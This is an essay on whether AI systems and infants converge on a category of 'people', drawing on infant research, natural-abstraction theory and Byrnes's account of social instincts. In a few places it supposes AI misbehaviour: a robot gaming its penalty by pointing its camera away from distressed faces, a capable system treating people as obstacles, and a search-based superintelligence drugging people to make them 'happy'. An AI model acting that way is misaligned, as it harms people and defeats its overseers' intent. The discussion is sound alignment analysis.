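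Real categories overlap, so one example rarely shows which of them a word names. Johnson and Suanda (2025) note that even when a parent plainly names an apple, the child still has to work out that the word doesn't mean "fruit", "red delicious", "stem" or "apple slice". A few more examples can make the meaning clear. Hearing "apple" for a green one rules out "red delicious", and hearing "pear" for a pear is a good hint that "apple" doesn't mean "fruit". The child's list of possible meanings has to be short, but it can include several for the same object.

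The same is true of words for people. A toddler who hears a parent call a visitor "the lady" might take the word to mean a person, a woman, that particular visitor or a face. To learn the word quickly, the toddler must already have a category close to the right one. But that doesn't show where the category came from. Infants begin linking common words to things at about six to nine months, and Jayaraman estimates that they have already been awake for 800 hours by three months. They could have learned the clusters by looking, inherited them, or both, so Wentworth needs a separate reason to think that other learners would find the same clusters.

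### When two learners must agree

Wentworth and Lorell see many signs that learners agree. People can talk to each other, neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise, and engineers can merge separately trained networks or graft part of one onto another. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a theorem about when learners are certain to agree.

Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, both meet creatures with a face and a voice, and both make the same predictions about which voices go with which faces. Each explains the connection with a latent variable, which is something a learner infers instead of observing. A latent variable can have two properties:

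- Mediation: once the learner knows the latent variable, the face provides no further information about the voice.
- Redundancy: the face alone is enough to work out the latent variable, and so is the voice alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a natural latent. One of their examples is the temperature of a gas. Any sizeable part of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the exact state of one part gives no further information about the state of a distant part.

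They prove that if Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's has the mediation property, Bob's variable always contains enough information to determine Alice's. Mediation means that Bob's variable accounts for everything the face and the voice have in common. Alice can work out her variable from either one alone, so it is part of what they have in common, and Bob's variable must contain it. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the conclusion.

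The distinction between people and dogs nearly has the redundancy property, since a face or a voice alone is usually enough to tell them apart. It lacks the mediation property, because even among people, a child's face predicts a higher voice. The proof still applies, because it requires only redundancy from Alice's variable. If Bob fully explains how faces and voices are correlated, his explanation must contain the distinction between people and dogs.

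This guarantee is limited because Bob's variable could be a complete record of the face, which trivially has the mediation property. His variable would then contain the difference between people and dogs only in the sense that any photograph does. The theorem also assumes that Bob has learned to make the same predictions as Alice, which a learner with less data, or with no reason to predict voices, might never do.

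Wentworth and Lorell tested the idea on a standard dataset of about 150 iris flowers. They ran a clustering program twice from different starting points and compared the two sets of labels. Each set had about 1.57 bits of uncertainty, and knowing one set reduced the uncertainty about the other to 0.22 bits, so the runs agreed closely. But both runs used the same program, flowers and four measurements, so this is a very easy test of whether different minds converge.

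*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) separates the claim that simple summaries of the world exist from the claim that many different systems learn to use them. Comparisons of trained neural networks bear on the second claim. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which is that networks represent the world more and more alike as they become more capable.

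In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that common measures of similarity between networks rise simply because the networks get bigger. When they corrected for this, most of the large-scale agreement disappeared, but the networks still matched on which things are close neighbours, even when they handled different kinds of data. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that agreement about how things are related extends to the large scale and generally grows with a model's capacity, while agreement about exact distances is much weaker. Two networks might both link nurses to doctors, and link people to animals before linking them to vehicles, but differ in the size of the gaps.

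Shared categories require agreement about which things are similar, so these results support Wentworth. But vision and language models learn from pictures and text that people made or selected, so their agreement is weak evidence about a system that learns from data nobody chose.

### How much infants' success adds

Let H be the claim that general learners converge on people as a category. Suppose, with invented numbers, that H starts with a probability of 0.5 and that infants would succeed with probability 0.95 if it were true. If *q* is the probability that they would succeed even if H were false, then by Bayes' theorem

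probability of H after infants succeed = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × *q*).

| Assumption about infants | *q* | Probability of H afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved detectors would make them succeed anyway | 0.9 | 0.51 |
| There is an even chance that they have such detectors | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| They have no such detectors | 0.3 | 0.76 |

The infants behave the same way in every row. If they have good detectors, their success is almost no evidence for H, because we would expect it whether or not H is true.

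The right value of *q* depends on the ability in question. A crude template would make a nine-minute-old baby follow a face whether or not H is true, so *q* is high for that result. It should be lower for the ten-month-olds who counted a humanlike toy and a doglike toy as two things, because both toys have faces and a three-blob template can't tell them apart. Even then, 0.3 may be too low, since an early bias could have given those infants months of extra practice with faces. The later and more detailed abilities are therefore better evidence for H than the earliest ones, although the argument from infants usually treats the earliest as stronger.

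Networks trained on children's head-camera videos avoid much of this difficulty, because evolved biases could help them only through the child, by affecting where the camera pointed.

### What a genome can point to

A newborn's starting point may be so crude because genes can't specify much more. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner compares the genome to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will learn a concept of trees during training, but nobody knows beforehand which of its circuits will hold the concept, or in what form. The engineer therefore can't write a program before training that finds the concept and counts the trees the AI believes exist.

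Turner argues that the same is true of the concepts people learn, such as death, family or being cheated. The genome can't specify a circuit that detects when someone is thinking about them, because it can't specify where in the brain they will be represented. But the nerve cells that carry signals from the senses are in predictable places, so Turner thinks the genome could quite easily wire a detector for cute faces to the cells leading out of the retina and have it trigger a reward. CONSPEC would be a circuit of roughly this kind.

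If the concept of a person formed in the same part of every brain, the genome could get around the problem by wiring a circuit to that place. Turner objects that people born blind develop very different functional areas, so the circuit would connect to the wrong place and they would lack whatever it contributes to caring about others. Arcaro's face-deprived monkeys provide some support for this objection, since they later fitted into ordinary social groups even though they had developed no stable face patches for such a circuit to use.

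Turner first gave less than a 4% chance that evolution had produced a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people. After talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he put the chance that the genome can detect several interesting mental events at 8%. He then lowered that to 3%, partly because of Daniel Lehrman's criticisms of the word "innate". These estimates are intuitions, and several readers thought he was far too confident.

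One of them proposed that an inborn circuit only has to match a learned concept roughly and temporarily. In imprinting, for example, a chick needs a crude rule such as "large, moving and nearby" only until it has learned what its parent looks like. Turner replied that imprinting works from what the chick can sense, so it isn't a case of the genome finding a learned concept. The two sides seem to agree about most of what happens in the chick and disagree mainly about whether it counts as access to a learned concept.

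Another critic pointed out that animals had circuits for controlling hunger, fear and other bodily states long before they had a cortex. If the newer parts of the brain learn partly by predicting those states, their concepts will be connected to the old circuits from the start. For example, thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off a bodily fear response. Turner agreed that he should have discussed the point, but asked for evidence that this connection gives the genome access to abstract concepts. The objection is good, but it applies best to concepts closely tied to bodily states, and it is less clear what bodily state would pick out people in general.

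### From a face to the thought of a person

Steven Byrnes of the Astera Institute gives a more detailed account in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024, updated as a preprint in May 2026). He divides the brain into two parts. The "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, starts with random connections and learns everything a person knows about the world. The "Steering Subsystem", mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits, including those that make pain bad and eating when hungry good.

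What the Learning Subsystem knows takes the form of an enormous number of patterns without labels. One of them might be active when a person realises that a friend has paid them a compliment, but the Steering Subsystem has no list showing which pattern means what. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. His solution works roughly as follows:

1. Inborn detectors in the Steering Subsystem respond to crude signs of another member of the species, such as a face, a way of walking, a voice or a touch.
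2. Any of these detectors can switch on a signal that Byrnes labels "thinking of a conspecific".
3. Detecting something important also pulls attention towards it, so that the Learning Subsystem is now occupied with the person.
4. Another part of the brain learns to predict the signal from whichever patterns are active at the time.
5. Later, those patterns can switch on the signal by themselves, for example when somebody mentions an absent friend.

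The shift of attention keeps the brain from learning the wrong connection. Without it, an infant absorbed in a rattle when its mother appears might connect the signal with rattles.

Byrnes is very confident about the detectors and the predictors, fairly confident about the role of attention, and much less confident about how particular social feelings arise. The experiments with newborns and chicks fit crude detectors, but they don't support detectors for an animal's own species. Byrnes infers that such detectors exist from the fact that nearly all animals treat their own species differently, for instance when mating or caring for young. His scheme would still work with broader detectors, as long as people were what usually triggered them during infancy.

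### What an AI without the cues would lack

A network that learned from ordinary video could learn patterns for people as detailed as an infant's. But it would have no detector to turn its camera towards people, so it would see them often only if they were common or worth watching for some other reason. It would also have no signal marking which of its patterns were about people, so its rewards couldn't depend on those patterns.

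Unlike a genome, engineers can examine a network after it has learned. They can train a readout to find the patterns that go with people, much as Orhan and Lake did for other categories. But the readout is limited by its labelled examples. If every labelled picture shows a face, it may miss a person whose face is hidden.

Connecting a reward to a detector creates another problem, which Byrnes illustrates in *Social drives 1* (2025) with a spider. A simple detector can make the sight of a spider unpleasant, but a spider is just as dangerous when nobody is looking at it. A learner punished only for seeing spiders will find that closing its eyes stops the punishment. Similarly, a robot penalized whenever its camera showed a distressed face might learn to point the camera elsewhere.

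Byrnes thinks the human brain largely avoids this because its learned predictors feed into the reward itself. Believing that a friend is in pain is unpleasant even if the friend is far away. In most reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error from rewards, the reward doesn't depend on what the system is thinking. To build one where it does, engineers would have to find the right thoughts, which is Turner's problem again. The human solution is also imperfect, since people sometimes look away from suffering because it is unpleasant to watch.

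### Representing people, giving them weight and caring about them

An AI might represent people without giving them special weight, or give them special weight without valuing their welfare for its own sake. A mouse, for example, gives great weight to the sounds of an approaching cat but has no interest in the cat's welfare.

| Claim | What would test it | What infants have shown |
|---|---|---|
| It represents people | Whether it can separate people from other things, including animals | Brain responses to faces by about six months, and use of the difference between people and dogs by ten months |
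| It gives people special weight | Whether it favours people over things that are just as common and eye-catching | A preference for face-like patterns within minutes of birth, though not only for human ones |
| It cares about people | Whether it helps them when it gets nothing else out of it | Very little |

The research on helpers and hinderers comes closest to evidence about care, but the largest study found no reliable preference for the helper. Even a strong preference would have shown only which character the infants liked, not whether they wanted the climber to reach the top.

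Byrnes's account also suggests that people can give others special weight without caring about them, since cruelty requires attention to people too. He proposes that the brain circuit behind compassion has a setting for friend or enemy. Another person's suffering is unpleasant when the circuit is set to "friend" and pleasant when it is set to "enemy".

Human sympathy can also miss some people and extend to things that are not human. Byrnes lists several reasons people may not sympathize with someone, such as seeing them as a machine or as unimportant, or not thinking about them. People also worry about teddy bears, and Byrnes gives the example of Blake Lemoine, an engineer who tried to help Google's chatbot LaMDA. Whether a chatbot deserves concern is disputed, but sympathy for a teddy bear is clearly a response to its appearance.

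Infant research is therefore strongest on whether a learner represents people, which is where alignment researchers need it least, because they can test the AI itself. Whether an AI cares about people is much harder to test, because it can behave kindly for other reasons, and the infant experiments offer almost no guide to how care would arise.

### Whether the category depends on the observer

A more basic objection is that no category is natural for every system. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that when two systems divide up the world in the same way, the main cause is similarity between the systems, which may have similar senses, surroundings, goals or memory limits. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera won't form the category "blue", however much data it collects.

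The essay illustrates the effect of goals with a game on a 6-by-6 grid of black and white squares. One player scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. Another scores points for making a white border around a black centre. Both players see the same grid, can make the same moves and have the same limited memory. The first would probably develop the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "border" and "centre".

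People could be a category of this sort. An infant depends on its carers for food, warmth and comfort, so it benefits from keeping track of them. A warehouse robot that only has to avoid collisions might need only the category "moving obstacle", which would include both people and forklift trucks. The face-deprived monkeys also suggest that needs matter, since they gave priority to the hands that fed and played with them.

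In the essay's comments, Wentworth agreed that systems need mostly the same environment to converge on the same abstractions, but not that they need the same senses or goals. People can't see infrared or radio waves, yet they developed concepts of both once they were capable enough. In his view, an environment contains a definite set of natural abstractions. Weak or specialised systems use only some of them, depending on their senses and goals, while a very capable general system will use nearly all of them because they are the most efficient way to get things done. He accepted that his hypothesis would be wrong if capable systems with different goals failed to converge.

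This reply is a good argument that a system would represent people. People build things, move things, give orders and switch machines off, so a system pursuing almost any ambitious goal in the human world will need to predict them. But the reply doesn't show that the system would give people special weight or care about them, because it could learn to understand them thoroughly as obstacles to its goals.

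It also gives up much of the original argument from infants. Infants aren't capable general systems, so if weaker learners use whichever abstractions suit their senses and needs, an infant's early categories may reflect the infant more than the world. The argument would then rest mainly on evidence from advanced learners.

### Human-made data as a substitute

Language models may not need an evolved bias toward people, because people already appear throughout their training text. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* points out that these models have mostly observed human writing and have had little direct contact with the physical world. Much of that writing describes what people did, wanted or believed. Predicting it gives a model constant practice at modelling people, somewhat as an infant's face bias fills its view with faces.

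The training text may also supply some of the weight a model gives to people. Byrnes uses the term "Approval Reward" for the inborn reward humans get from pleasing people they like or admire. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), he says that language models behave to some extent as if they had it, because they are trained so much by imitating humans. He takes no side on whether this would last in more powerful language models. He thinks an agent trained mainly by reinforcement learning would have nothing like it unless programmers wrote it into the reward, and that nobody yet knows how to do that.

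Byrnes is more pessimistic in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. An AI can do impressive things by imitating skilled people or by searching for actions that produce a desired result. Imitation brings ordinary human restraint, but search doesn't. An AI that searches, if told that it is good for a person to be happy, might conclude that drugging them is the most reliable method. He thinks any system able to go far beyond human knowledge will have to rely on search.

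To explain why, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and finding that they had built a new science. He argues that they would have needed to choose which new ideas to keep based on their results, and that over the centuries this selection would outweigh the influence of the original human text.

A commenter objected that people also make plans and choose actions for their results, but their social instincts usually stop them from doing so ruthlessly. A model that imitated people well enough might show the same restraint when making its own discoveries. The commenter also noted that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language models' training, which casts doubt on Byrnes's claim that their abilities come almost entirely from imitation. If he is wrong, models may already combine imitation with reinforcement learning,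 and their behaviour is better evidence about the combination than he allows.

*I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) warns that a language model's training text contains no examples of a superintelligent AI. If further training made a model superintelligent, it would have to extrapolate from the humanlike character it had learned to play, and the result might not be what people would want.

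Human-made data and an inborn cue also differ in how long their influence lasts. In Byrnes's account, the infant's detectors stay fixed while its understanding changes, so they can keep correcting what it learns. He also holds that a learned desire lasts only while rewards keep supporting it. If that applies to AI, the weight a model learned from text to give people could fade once most of its training was on tasks where people made no difference. Researchers could test this by measuring how much reward a model gives up to avoid harming a person, before and after long training on such tasks.

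### Animal, agent or human

Even if a learner did converge on a category, that category might not be "human". Three-month-olds seem to treat a horse as familiar after seeing pictures of people, one-year-olds expect a circle to pursue a goal efficiently, and the face units in neural networks respond to dogs.

There is still good reason to expect a capable learner to find the category "human" as well. Members of one species share most of their genes and their body plan, so meeting a few people reveals a great deal about the rest. People also talk, unlike any other animal a learner is likely to meet. But "animal" and "agent" are useful categories too. Knowing that something is an animal helps predict that it will eat, and knowing that it is an agent helps predict that it will go around an obstacle. A good learner would probably have all three categories, and narrower ones such as "child" and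 "nurse".

Nobody knows how similarly different minds would arrange these overlapping categories. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* discusses whether an orange is a kind of ball or a kind of fruit, and leaves open whether the world favours one arrangement or each mind makes its own. The choice of category matters much more for people than for oranges, because a system whose goals depend on "agents" rather than "people" might give no consideration to someone in a coma.

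A useful test would give a system choices in which the categories "human" and "agent" conflict, such as whether to protect an unconscious person or a robot that is carrying out a plan. The same test would show whether a language model had learned from human-written text a category close to "human", or one broad enough to include the talking animals and thinking machines in fiction.
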